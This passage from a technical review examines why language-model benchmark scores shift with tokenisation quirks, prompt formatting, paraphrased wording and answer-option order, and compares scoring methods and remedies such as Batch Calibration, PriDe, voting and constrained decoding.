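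Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these vectors to find the tokens automatically. In most models, they looked for unusually short input vectors. Some models, however, use the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. Training these models does change the vectors of unused tokens, pushing them all in a similar direction because they are never the right answer. For these models, they looked for vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the average vector of known unused tokens. They then took the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

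This typically confirmed 0.1–1% of a model's tokens as undertrained. For OLMo v1.7, whose training text is public, the vector measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in that text. The choice of training text also affects how many tokens fail. GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo v1.7 use the same tokeniser, which GPT-NeoX-20B's developers built from that model's training text. Only 10 tokens failed in GPT-NeoX-20B, compared with 178 in OLMo v1.7, which was trained on different text.

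Newer models still have trouble with some tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemma 4 models, to repeat every token on their lists, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task for between 12% and 20% of tokens. This is not an estimate of how many tokens are rarely trained, because a model can also miscount the letters of a common token. One model described "fortawesome" as a fort-building game, but correctly described "fort awesome", with a space, as a library of icons.

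Tang and colleagues repaired such tokens by replacing them with other tokens that spell the same string. Undoing each token's last merge repaired only 38–44% in the three models where they tried it, but searching for the best split of each token repaired 85.1% on average across all ten. They also tested five models on answering questions about the strings, copying them and completing code. Replacing the tokens raised accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. The unusual tokens therefore caused many of the errors, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. Some of these strings are probably rare in any form, and a better split cannot supply facts the model never learned.

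### Models without a fixed tokeniser

Byte-level models replace the token list with the 256 possible values of a byte. Every text then has exactly one split, so a prompt that ends with a complete word cannot end partway through a token. Rarely trained tokens largely disappear too, though Land and Bartolo note that 13 of the byte values never occur in UTF-8, the standard text encoding.

The main drawback of byte-level models is that their sequences are longer. In Hayase and colleagues' English sample, tokens averaged 4.5 characters, nearly all of which take one byte each. A byte-level transformer would therefore process about 4.5 times as many positions, and its attention layers would compute about 20 times as many scores.

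Some designs avoid most of this extra computation by grouping bytes inside the network. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer starts a new group where the next byte is hard for a small model to predict. H-Net learns where to put the boundaries along with its other weights. In both, the largest part of the network runs once per group instead of once per byte. Neither uses later text to place a boundary, so the end of a prompt does not create a split that longer text would have avoided.

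ByteSampler makes an existing model predict bytes without retraining, which helps to separate boundary errors from the effects of hidden spelling. On English text cut at random places, OLMo2-1B needed 6.94 bits per character with ordinary tokenisation and 0.87 with ByteSampler (lower is better). The original model needed 0.85 when it predicted whole tokens from a token boundary. ByteSampler thus removes almost all of the boundary errors, but the network still receives token numbers, which do not show how each token is spelled. A true byte-level model would receive the letters, though it would still have to learn to count them. If it were a decoder-only transformer, it would also still have a causal mask and need some way to represent order, so removing the tokeniser would not remove these sources of order and position effects.

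A byte-level model can pick up errors from a tokeniser it doesn't use. Developers can train one to match an existing token model's probabilities, after converting them into probabilities for bytes. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes a shortcut for this conversion that follows only the tokens in the text. If the text contains the token "is", the shortcut calculates the next byte's probabilities from the tokens that can follow "is" and leaves out longer tokens such as "isk". The partial-token problem then distorts the probabilities that the byte-level model learns from. Adding a marker to the end of every token avoids this, because the marker distinguishes a finished "is" from the beginning of "isk".

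## Formatting and wording of the prompt

Writing "ANSWER -" instead of "Answer:" in a prompt replaces a few common tokens with others, and a human reader would hardly notice. Changes this small have moved the measured accuracy of some models by tens of percentage points, even though they don't hide letters, end the prompt inside a token or add a rarely trained token. Researchers disagree about how much of this effect comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

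### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts of the same prompt. Its basic unit is a field such as `Passage: <text>`, which has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the descriptor's capitalisation but not the word itself, replace the separator with another that people use, and join fields with a space, a line break or a string such as `||`. In lists of options, it also varies the numbering (A, 1 or I) and the brackets around it. For example, it treats `Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>` and `PASSAGE - <text> || ANSWER - <text>` as equivalent. Any solved examples in the prompt use the same format as the question.

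The grammar yields hundreds of formats for a task, and running all of them on every question takes a lot of computation. Sclar and colleagues' search program, FormatSpread, uses Thompson sampling to concentrate on formats that might be the best or the worst. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy. Suppose all accuracies start out equally likely, and the model then answers 14 of 20 questions correctly with one format and 8 of 20 with another. The formats' distributions become Beta(15, 7), with a mean of 68%, and Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 41%. The program draws a random value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on another 20 questions and updates that format's distribution. The draw for a format that started badly is sometimes high, so the program can still test it again. After half of the allotted evaluations, the program starts picking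 the format with the lowest draw instead, to find the worst one.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs. With 51,200 runs, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the runs equally among the formats came within 4 points.

Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in the prompt. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points across the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models they tested. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. When they searched 320 formats with one example in the prompt, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5.

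The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time.

These models are from 2023 or earlier, so the figures say little about the size of the effect today. The individual cases are still useful, because each differs in only one element of the format:

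| Change to the format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A space replaces the colon in `passage:{}` and `answer:{}` | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| `Passage::{} Answer::{}` gains a space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| `input:: {}` and `output:: {}` lose the space after the double colon | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| `COMMENT` and `ANSWER` become lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| `Passage` and `Answer` become upper case | 37.2% | 44.1% |

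Each row is a different task. Adding a space helped in one task and removing it helped in another, and the same was true of capital letters. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

Improving a format one small change at a time doesn't work well for the same reason. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. This happened in about 33% of the chains, which is what you would expect if the three accuracies were in random order.

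The 4.3% in the first row is oddly low. The task was to say which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained, so random guessing would give about 25%. The colon must have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. A model that gave every passage the same rare label would score about this low.

### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

Evaluators usually either compare the model's written answer with the expected one or rank the options by their probability as the next piece of text. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods exaggerate sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark that GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the original prompts.

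Hua and colleagues scored Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge science questions by ranking the answer options, and its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they instead had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the model's response matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost the same result.

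This matters for FormatSpread because Sclar and colleagues also scored mainly by ranking. With ranking, a correct answer can't be marked wrong for its phrasing, since the model writes nothing, but the score depends only on the probabilities immediately after the prompt. If a chat model is about to write "The correct answer is B", it gives every bare letter a low probability at that point, and the most probable letter may not be the one it would eventually write. In such cases, a change in ranking accuracy doesn't show that the model's answer has changed.

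Other evidence suggests that this is only part of the explanation. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the two scoring methods on eight open models and 52 tasks, using formats built from components like those in Sclar and colleagues' grammar. For all eight models, scores varied less across formats with ranking than with written answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats averaged 0.015 with ranking and 0.16 with written answers, which had to match the expected answer exactly. Hua and colleagues' Gemma result would suggest the opposite, that scores vary more with ranking.

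The difference may come from the two solved examples that Seleznyov and colleagues put in every prompt. These show the model that a bare answer comes next, which makes the probabilities at that point more meaningful. Sclar and colleagues also used solved examples, and most of their models were not chat models, so Gemma's instability under ranking is weak evidence that the spreads they measured were artefacts.

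Sclar and colleagues found that changing one element of a format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when they matched written text, but in only 11% when they ranked the options. This suggests that strict matching accounts for some of the sensitivity. Their GPT-3.5 figures are especially vulnerable to this problem because they had no access to the full probabilities and had to match text. Running FormatSpread again on the same models with a judge would show how much of the remaining sensitivity is due to ranking.

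As with reordered options, the average can stay steady while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. Only 73% of the questions had answers that were all right or all wrong. The share was 86% for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The models picked the most probable token at every step, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

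Gemma-2's mean accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about 90% and barely changed between templates. If the 50 questions were typical, its worst-case accuracy was between 77% and 86%. Questions on which the model gave several different wrong answers also count as stable in the 73% figure, so it underestimates how often the answers changed.

The judge also made model rankings more consistent, though not always by much. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On GPQA, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Including the three commercial models raised the GPQA figure to 0.90, probably because large gaps between models are harder to reverse.

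### Answers that a program cannot read

A program that scores written answers gives zero both to wrong answers and to answers it cannot read. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measures the two separately. The Format Sensitivity Index is another name for the spread. The Parseability Sensitivity Index is the corresponding gap in the share of responses from which the scoring program can extract an answer.

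Mehta tested four models on seven tasks with five wrappers, which are templates that put the same question in a different layout and ask for the answer in a particular form. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

One wrapper asked for a JSON object and forbade markdown, but Phi-4 began 85.3% of its responses with a markdown code fence. The program could read only 2.8% of the responses, and accuracy was 0.7%, though many of the answers inside the fences may have been correct. Holding model, task and wrapper fixed, Mehta found that a 10-point fall in the share of readable responses was associated with an 8.2-point fall in accuracy.

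The wrappers also differ in length, which could affect accuracy by itself. Mehta padded the prompts with spaces to make their lengths more similar, then separately analysed the groups whose token counts differed by no more than 5%. The average accuracy gap was 39.4 points in those groups and 39.1 in the full data, so length was not the main cause of the gap.

Some of the unreadable answers may be due to the test's limit of 24 tokens per response, which left little room for reasoning when one wrapper asked the model to reason before answering. Random sampling also contributes to the gaps. Five runs with the same model, question and wrapper gave more than one answer in 42.3% of cases, so Qwen's gap of 2.4 points could be partly noise. The study is from July 2026, but its newest model dates from 2024.

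Whether an unreadable answer counts as a measurement error depends on the use. To test whether Phi-4 can answer science questions, an evaluator should remove the code fence and score what is inside. But if another program expects plain JSON, the fence can make that program fail even when the answer is correct, and the model did disobey an instruction. Reporting accuracy and parseability separately serves both purposes.

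### Newer models and remedies

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two large models from early 2025 on ten of their tasks. The average spread over formats was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On individual tasks, the large models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points.

GPT-4.1's average accuracy was 62.4%, only slightly higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's 60.5%, yet its spread was about a sixth as large. High accuracy limits how much answers can change, but these accuracies are too similar for that to explain GPT-4.1's stability. Some of the difference may come from how reliably the models write answers in the expected form, because exact matching penalises any deviation.

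Seleznyov and colleagues' main aim was to compare remedies. The most effective on balanced tasks was Batch Calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for certain labels. For each label y and question x, it replaces the log-probability log p(y | x) with

log p(y | x) − mean of log p(y | xᵢ) over a batch of questions xᵢ

and picks the label with the highest result. Suppose a change of separator adds 2 to the log-probability of "religion" for every passage in the stereotype task. The mean for "religion" also rises by 2, so the subtraction cancels the change exactly. The correction can't remove an effect that differs from question to question.

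Batch Calibration raised average accuracy in all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread in six. This suggests that much of the sensitivity in these models comes from shifts in their preference for certain labels, which would also explain accuracies far below chance. However, the method can't distinguish whether a model favours a label because of bias or because that label is usually correct. When Seleznyov and colleagues selected questions so that 90% had the same label, Batch Calibration's performance declined the most. Its average rank among five methods went from 2.6 to 3.2 (1 is best), behind plain prompting at 2.7.

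Averaging each label's probability over several formats reduced the spread in four of the eight models. It also lowered accuracy, because one format with very bad results can pull the average towards the wrong label. A majority vote is less vulnerable to this and needs no access to probabilities, so it also works with commercial models. Voting cut GPT-4.1's spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, with almost no change in accuracy. Both methods require running the model once per format.

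Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added weights on examples in varied formats. This raised accuracy considerably, but it reduced the spread in accuracy across formats in only one of the eight models and increased it in another. When the training examples came from an unrelated dataset, accuracy fell below that of plain prompting. Adding a penalty for giving different predictions under two formats made both accuracy and spread worse than fine-tuning on varied formats alone. By contrast, Ghosh and Jyothi made models more robust to unusual token splits by training on varied splits, so the result may depend on the training set-up as well as the kind of variation.

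Constrained decoding is the direct remedy for unreadable answers. It blocks every next token that would break the required form. For example, if the answer must be a JSON object, the model can't wrap it in a code fence. Mehta recommends constrained decoding but did not test it. Even with this remedy, the format can still change which answer the model gives.

Users can also make the prompt more specific. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that those with higher average performance also gave more stable results. They attribute this to technical terms from the subject area and explicit instructions. A program that rewrote prompts along these lines reduced performance variance in code generation by 40.7%. But variance has to shrink as success rates approach 100%, so some of the added stability may follow from better performance.

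### Changes of wording

Changing the format of a prompt without changing the prompt's meaning is easy, because the words stay the same. Testing sensitivity to wording is harder, since few synonyms mean exactly the same thing.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the text in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms. The other rearranged the sentences, for example from active to passive, but kept the words where possible. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points and rearranged sentences by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract grammar.

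An example from Kostić and colleagues raises doubts about their MMLU figure. The original question is about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The rewritten version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and changes the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The instructions said to keep technical terms, but these options are names of theories, and once reworded they no longer name those theories. A psychology student could reasonably hesitate over them too. The researchers report no check of whether people could still answer the rewritten questions.

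The scores are what we would expect if rewriting made a fixed share of the questions unanswerable. All 20 models that started above 55% lost between about 10% and 15% of their original score, whether they had 3 billion weights or 235 billion. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Unanswerable questions would also explain why larger models lost more points on MMLU, because a model that knows more answers loses more points when questions become unanswerable. Kostić and colleagues instead present the larger losses as evidence that size doesn't bring robustness. Memorised benchmark questions could produce a similar pattern, though, so we can't determine the cause from the scores alone.

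The other benchmarks have fewer technical names that rewording could destroy, or they include the answer in the text. For SQuAD, where the model extracts an answer from a Wikipedia passage, the instructions for substituting synonyms protected the answer from changes. The average F1 score, which measures how many words the response shares with the correct answer, fell by 3.38 points with synonyms and 2.72 with new sentence structures. These drops are similar, so most of the contrast between changing words and changing grammar comes from MMLU. Larger models were also steadier on SQuAD and on AMEGA, a set of clinical questions with free-form answers.

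A prompt's tone can affect accuracy even when the task is unchanged. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 62.7% to 57.2% with moderately toxic wording. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash was smaller and not statistically significant.

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that improve results without mentioning the task. A language model generated candidates about personas, rituals or styles, a filter rejected those containing words related to the task, and the search kept and varied the most successful ones. With the resulting prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step.

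These prompts don't mean the same as the ones they replace, so the result doesn't measure robustness as defined here. The scoring may also explain part of the result again. With the step-by-step instruction, Qwen3.5-27B got only 33% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, which is implausibly low for a model of this kind. The successful prompts still required the model to answer the question directly, so they may have produced shorter answers that were easier to extract, rather than better reasoning.

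### Why the format can change the answer

A transformer with suitable weights could give the same answer to prompts that differ only in their separators, so format sensitivity is not a limitation of the architecture. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why trained models often fail to do this.

Next-token training may be one reason models are sensitive to format. Layout helps to predict what kind of text comes next, because quizzes, web forms, programs and chat logs are laid out differently. A model that learned this would treat the format as a cue to the kind of document it is continuing. Phi-4's code fences are a plausible example. In markdown documents, JSON usually appears inside a code block, and the model reproduced this pattern even though the prompt forbade it.

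None of the format studies above tests this account by intervention. A direct test would train two models on the same text, using particular layouts for particular kinds of document in one model and random layouts in the other. It would then compare how sensitive the two models are to formatting. Fine-tuning on varied formats did not reduce the spread, but this is not strong evidence against the account, since a short round of training may not undo associations learned during a much longer one.

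Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt had used, based on LLaMA-2-7B's vector at the prompt's final position. Using the 100 directions along which these vectors varied most, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks. The more accurately it could tell the formats apart using only the top two directions, the larger the spread in the model's accuracy across formats tended to be. The correlation was 0.42 with one solved example in the prompt and 0.56 with five.

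This shows that the vector that determines the answer clearly encodes the format, but not that this encoding causes errors. A model whose accuracy didn't vary with format would also need to encode the format to continue in the same style. Sclar and colleagues did not remove the format information from the vectors to see whether the spread shrank, so they did not test whether the correlation is causal.

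Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, go further with a mathematical analysis and an intervention. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that two equivalent prompts produce at the same layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability the network goes on to give token y. If the vectors are close, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the difference in log-probability as

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

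where g is the gradient, which measures how strongly log π(y | h) responds to a small change in each component of h₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side can't exceed ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, the length of the gradient times the distance between the vectors. If this product is close to zero, the two prompts must give token y nearly the same probability, as far as the approximation holds.

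Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion weights, using 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the product of the two from rising. By contrast, an image classifier moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Their explanation is that language models spread prompts with the same meaning apart instead of grouping them.

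However, the answer can stay the same even when the upper limit is large, because the network can move the vectors far apart in directions that don't affect the answer. Suppose the vectors differ by (3, 4) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.3). The lengths are 5 and 0.5, so the limit is 2.5, but the estimated change is 0.4 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, which caps the distance at 2. They can't have done this for the language models, because distances there reached 70. Some of the growth in distance may only reflect vectors getting longer as each layer adds to them.

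Their intervention is stronger evidence. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Before any replacement, the correct answer's log-probability in Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

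The experiment confirms that these vectors carry much of the format's effect. But making an internal state identical should make the outputs more similar whatever caused the difference, and in the last layer it would make them identical. So the experiment doesn't show whether distance matters more than direction, or why training leaves the prompts so far apart. The intervention also isn't a practical remedy, because it copies one prompt's errors along with its correct answers.

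The templates may account for part of the measured difference. Some end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the obvious next token, while others end with the text of the last option, after which a line break would be just as natural. With the second kind, the correct letter can lose probability without any other letter overtaking it. This could also be why, in all but two of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the question did. In that case, the models were responding to a real difference in what text should come next, and comparing the options with each other would show less sensitivity than the raw probabilities do.

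Liu and Chu also compared kinds of edits by how far they moved the vectors. Typing errors usually had the largest effect, followed by changes in spacing, punctuation or capital letters, and then synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenisation, because a typing error often breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces while a synonym leaves most tokens intact. Synonyms nevertheless caused substantial drops in Kostić and colleagues' tests. Either the distance the vectors move is a poor guide to which edits change an answer, or many of those synonyms changed the meaning of the question.

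## The order of answer options

Reordering a question's answer options rarely changes its meaning, because every word stays the same, whereas rewording the question can change its meaning by accident. If the model's answer changes after reordering, and random sampling is not the cause, the change must come from an option's label, its place in the list or the options that come before it.

### Labels and places

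Suppose a model tends to answer "A" when it is unsure. In a list that begins with "A. Mars", this favours Mars. A tendency to pick the first option would also favour Mars. The usual test can't distinguish these causes because it reorders the options but leaves the letters in alphabetical order, so the first option is always labelled A.

An experimenter can separate a preference for a label from a preference for a position by moving each label with its option, as in "C. Venus, A. Mars, B. Jupiter". A preference for the letter A then favours Mars wherever it is listed, while a preference for the first position favours whichever option comes first. Another way is to remove the labels, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues tried in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). According to Hanna and Feng, this reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy. Song and colleagues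 cite the same work as evidence that preferences for label tokens are a major source of the bias.

A model's preference for a letter and its preference for a place in the list can have different causes. To answer with a letter, the model must give that letter's token a high probability, and some letters may be more common after "Answer:" in the training text. A preference for a place can also come from the causal mask and the positional encoding.

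### Dividing out a preference

Chujie Zheng's group also proposed a correction called PriDe. It treats the probability of each letter as the product of a prior for the letter, which is the same for every question, and a score for the option beside it:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × score(option at that letter)

In this invented example, the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the other letters. The scores are 0.50 for Jupiter, 0.30 for Mars, 0.15 for Venus and 0.05 for Earth, so a model without a preference would call Jupiter the largest planet. Rotating the options gives these probabilities:

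| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Mars 0.46 | Jupiter 0.38 | Venus 0.12 | Earth 0.04 |
| Order 2 | Jupiter 0.67 | Venus 0.10 | Earth 0.03 | Mars 0.20 |
| Order 3 | Venus 0.26 | Earth 0.04 | Mars 0.26 | Jupiter 0.43 |
| Order 4 | Earth 0.10 | Mars 0.29 | Jupiter 0.48 | Venus 0.14 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.296 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |

In order 1, the preference for A makes Mars the most probable answer. An evaluator sees only the probabilities but can recover the priors from them. Each option appears once under each letter, so the scores contribute the same factor to every column's geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of its four entries). Scaling the four means to add up to one therefore gives the priors, 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others. Dividing the probabilities in order 1 by these priors gives 1.15, 1.92, 0.58 and 0.19, which scale to 0.30, 0.50,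 0.15 and 0.05. The most probable answer is then Jupiter.

With PriDe, the evaluator rotates the options for only about 5% of the questions and applies the estimated prior to the rest. Rotation cancels out the effect of the options' content, so a label that is usually correct can't distort the estimate, whereas it can with Batch Calibration. If the letters stay in alphabetical order, the estimate combines preferences for labels and positions, and dividing by it removes both. Like Batch Calibration, PriDe corrects only a preference that all questions share.

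### Changes that a fixed preference does not explain

A fixed preference can decide the answer on its own in a weak model. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits each, which saves memory but damages the model. They then asked it what would be most useful at home during a power failure. It answered "A" under all four rotations of the options, so it chose the flashlights and batteries only when they were at A. When its probabilities were averaged over the four orders, the flashlights and batteries came first with 0.38, and the runner-up had 0.24. Khan and colleagues picked this question by a rule designed to find such cases, so it illustrates how averaging can cancel a preference but doesn't show how often that happens.

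With unrounded weights, the same model had a much weaker preference, but its answers still differed in 42% of pairs of orders. Khan and colleagues then averaged its probabilities over the four rotations of the original list and, separately, over the four rotations of the reversed list. Each average includes every option once under every letter, which should cancel most of a fixed preference. The two averages still led to different answers on 19% of the questions, and on 15% with the larger Qwen3-1.7B. Much of the remaining instability must depend on the question, for example on which options come before others.

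Hanna and Feng found more evidence of this in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four possible places of the correct answer. Telling the model to reason before answering cut this from 5.6 points to 0.8 on MMLU, so the model had almost stopped favouring any place. But the share of questions on which its answer changed at least once over four rotations fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

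### Generative models

The other models in Hanna and Feng's study changed their answers less often. When answering directly, GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20.3% of the MMLU questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 22.5%. On the easier ARC-Challenge questions, the figures were 6.1% and 8.4%.

Song and colleagues provide the most informative test of newer models, because they also repeated questions with the options in the same order. They used 1,700 questions, 1,200 at graduate level and 500 from law exams, with 4 to 32 options each. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. The generative models ran at low reasoning effort.

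GPT-6.1-sol stayed correct in all eight orders on 88.9% of the questions it had answered correctly in the original order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on smaller shares, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 75.7%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 64.1% and GLM-5.3-Flash on 52.0%. Most of the losses were on questions that were difficult for at least one model. Of the 487 questions that all these models and two versions of Jev initially answered correctly, GPT-6.1-sol stayed correct in every order on 98.4%, Gemini on 97.7%, Claude on 96.1% and DeepSeek on 92.6%.

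Like GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gives varying answers even when the order of options is fixed. When Song and colleagues sent it the same request eight times for each question, it changed its choice at least once on 46.3% of the questions. With eight different orders, this share rose only to 51.1%. Across the six generative models, reordering raised the share by 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points, compared with almost 26 for each version of Jev.

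These differences probably understate the effect of order on generative models. A question whose answer already changes when it is merely repeated counts as changed in both tests, so it adds nothing to the difference even if reordering makes its answer less stable.

Song and colleagues moved each label with its option, so a simple preference for one label would favour the same option in all eight orders and should not, by itself, change the answer. This suggests that changes in the answer come from the options' places or relative order. But Song and colleagues do not settle on a cause, because they did not vary labels and places independently and don't know how Jev's commercial interface represents them.

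*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports much smaller effects on the LSAT, an entrance exam for law schools. Eight reasoning models answered 1,037 questions from earlier tests, once in the original order and once with the five options shuffled. The share of answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right ranged from 0.5% (GPT-5) to 6.2% (QwQ-32B) for the six larger models, but was 29.7% and 25.0% for the two small models, which have 7 and 8 billion weights. Accuracy barely changed for any of the eight models because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The 7-billion model, for example, lost 150 correct answers and gained 158.

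The LSAT figures are lower partly because they cover two orders instead of eight and leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. GPT-5 also got about 99% of the questions right in both orders, so few of its answers could have switched between right and wrong.

Shuffling the options moves the correct one into a favoured place about as often as out of one, so a model with a real preference for a place would show balanced gains and losses. Ku found this balance in the small models and concluded that their changes were random and not due to position, but the balance fits either explanation. The study's repetition test is better evidence of randomness. When Ku asked each question five times without reordering the options, the small models gave the same answer every time on only 35.3% and 44.6% of the questions, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.

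### Decision models

Repetition explains much less of the instability in decision models. The imitation of Jev that lost 23.2% of its correct answers under reordering was the steadiest of twelve that Song and colleagues tested. The other eleven lost between 30.0% and 64.2%, but none of the twelve lost more than 1.3% under repetition.

Liu and colleagues measured the worst-case accuracy of ten decision models, testing each question with K options in K orders so that every option appeared once in every position. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, worst-case accuracy was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than average accuracy. Mammoth, the largest open model, with 27 billion weights, fell from an average of 77.3% to a worst case of 66.9%. OpenAI's Decisions API fell from 56.2% to 35.1%, and the small model Tacit 1.7B fell from about 30% to 11%. Size helped less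 than one might expect, as Mammoth's loss was only about 3 points smaller than that of d3-nano, which has 2.2 billion weights.

The loss of accuracy grew with the number of options. In one test, CLINC150, the model sorts a user's message into one of 151 kinds of request. When Liu and colleagues offered four of these, the worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's model was 97.8% of its average accuracy. With all 151, it was 44.2%.

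Part of this growth comes from the measure, because a question with four options has to pass in four orders, while one with 151 options has to pass in 151. If a model answered correctly in 99% of orders, independently each time, it would get a question right in all four orders 96% of the time, but in all 151 only 22% of the time. The pairwise flip rate doesn't depend on the number of orders in this way. For OpenAI's model, it was 13.5% on CLINC150 with all 151 options and 37.9% on MMLU-Pro with ten. So a longer list does not necessarily make the answer more likely to change between any two orders. Testing the same number of orders at each length would show how much the length itself matters.

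The losses also accumulate when a task takes several decisions. Liu and colleagues used Mind2Web, in which a model has to choose the right element of a web page at each step, and counted a task as correct only if every step so far was right. Mammoth's worst-case success rate was 88.8% of its average after one step and 53.8% after five. The second figure is close to the 55% expected if each of the five steps independently kept 88.8%. After ten steps, nine of the ten models made different sequences of choices under two different option orders more than half the time.

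### Comparing the remedies

Liu and colleagues applied eight remedies, some in several versions, to their own decision model with 1.7 billion weights. The table shows the main results, averaged over seven datasets. The worst-case loss is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, and the last column gives the number of runs for a ten-option question.

| Remedy | Average accuracy | Worst-case loss (points) | Runs |
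|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1 |
| PriDe | 67.9% | 12.5 | 1.45 |
| Calibration with one temperature per place | 68.0% | 10.4 | 1 |
| Shuffled training, 2 rounds | 68.6% | 9.8 | 1 |
| Shuffled training, 4 rounds | 67.7% | 9.5 | 1 |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 | 2 |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 |
| Shortlist, then average over its rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 10.4 |
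| Separate encoding | 60.5% | 0 | 11 short ones |
| Tree attention added without retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 1 |
| Tree attention used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1 |

PriDe did the most harm on small datasets. CLINC150 had 200 questions, so the 5% sample left only ten for estimating a prior over 151 places, and the worst-case loss rose from 10.7 to 16.9 points. On larger datasets, PriDe made almost no difference. The other calibration method, which rescales the log-probability at each place, helped just as little. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the model's order sensitivity depends on the particular question.

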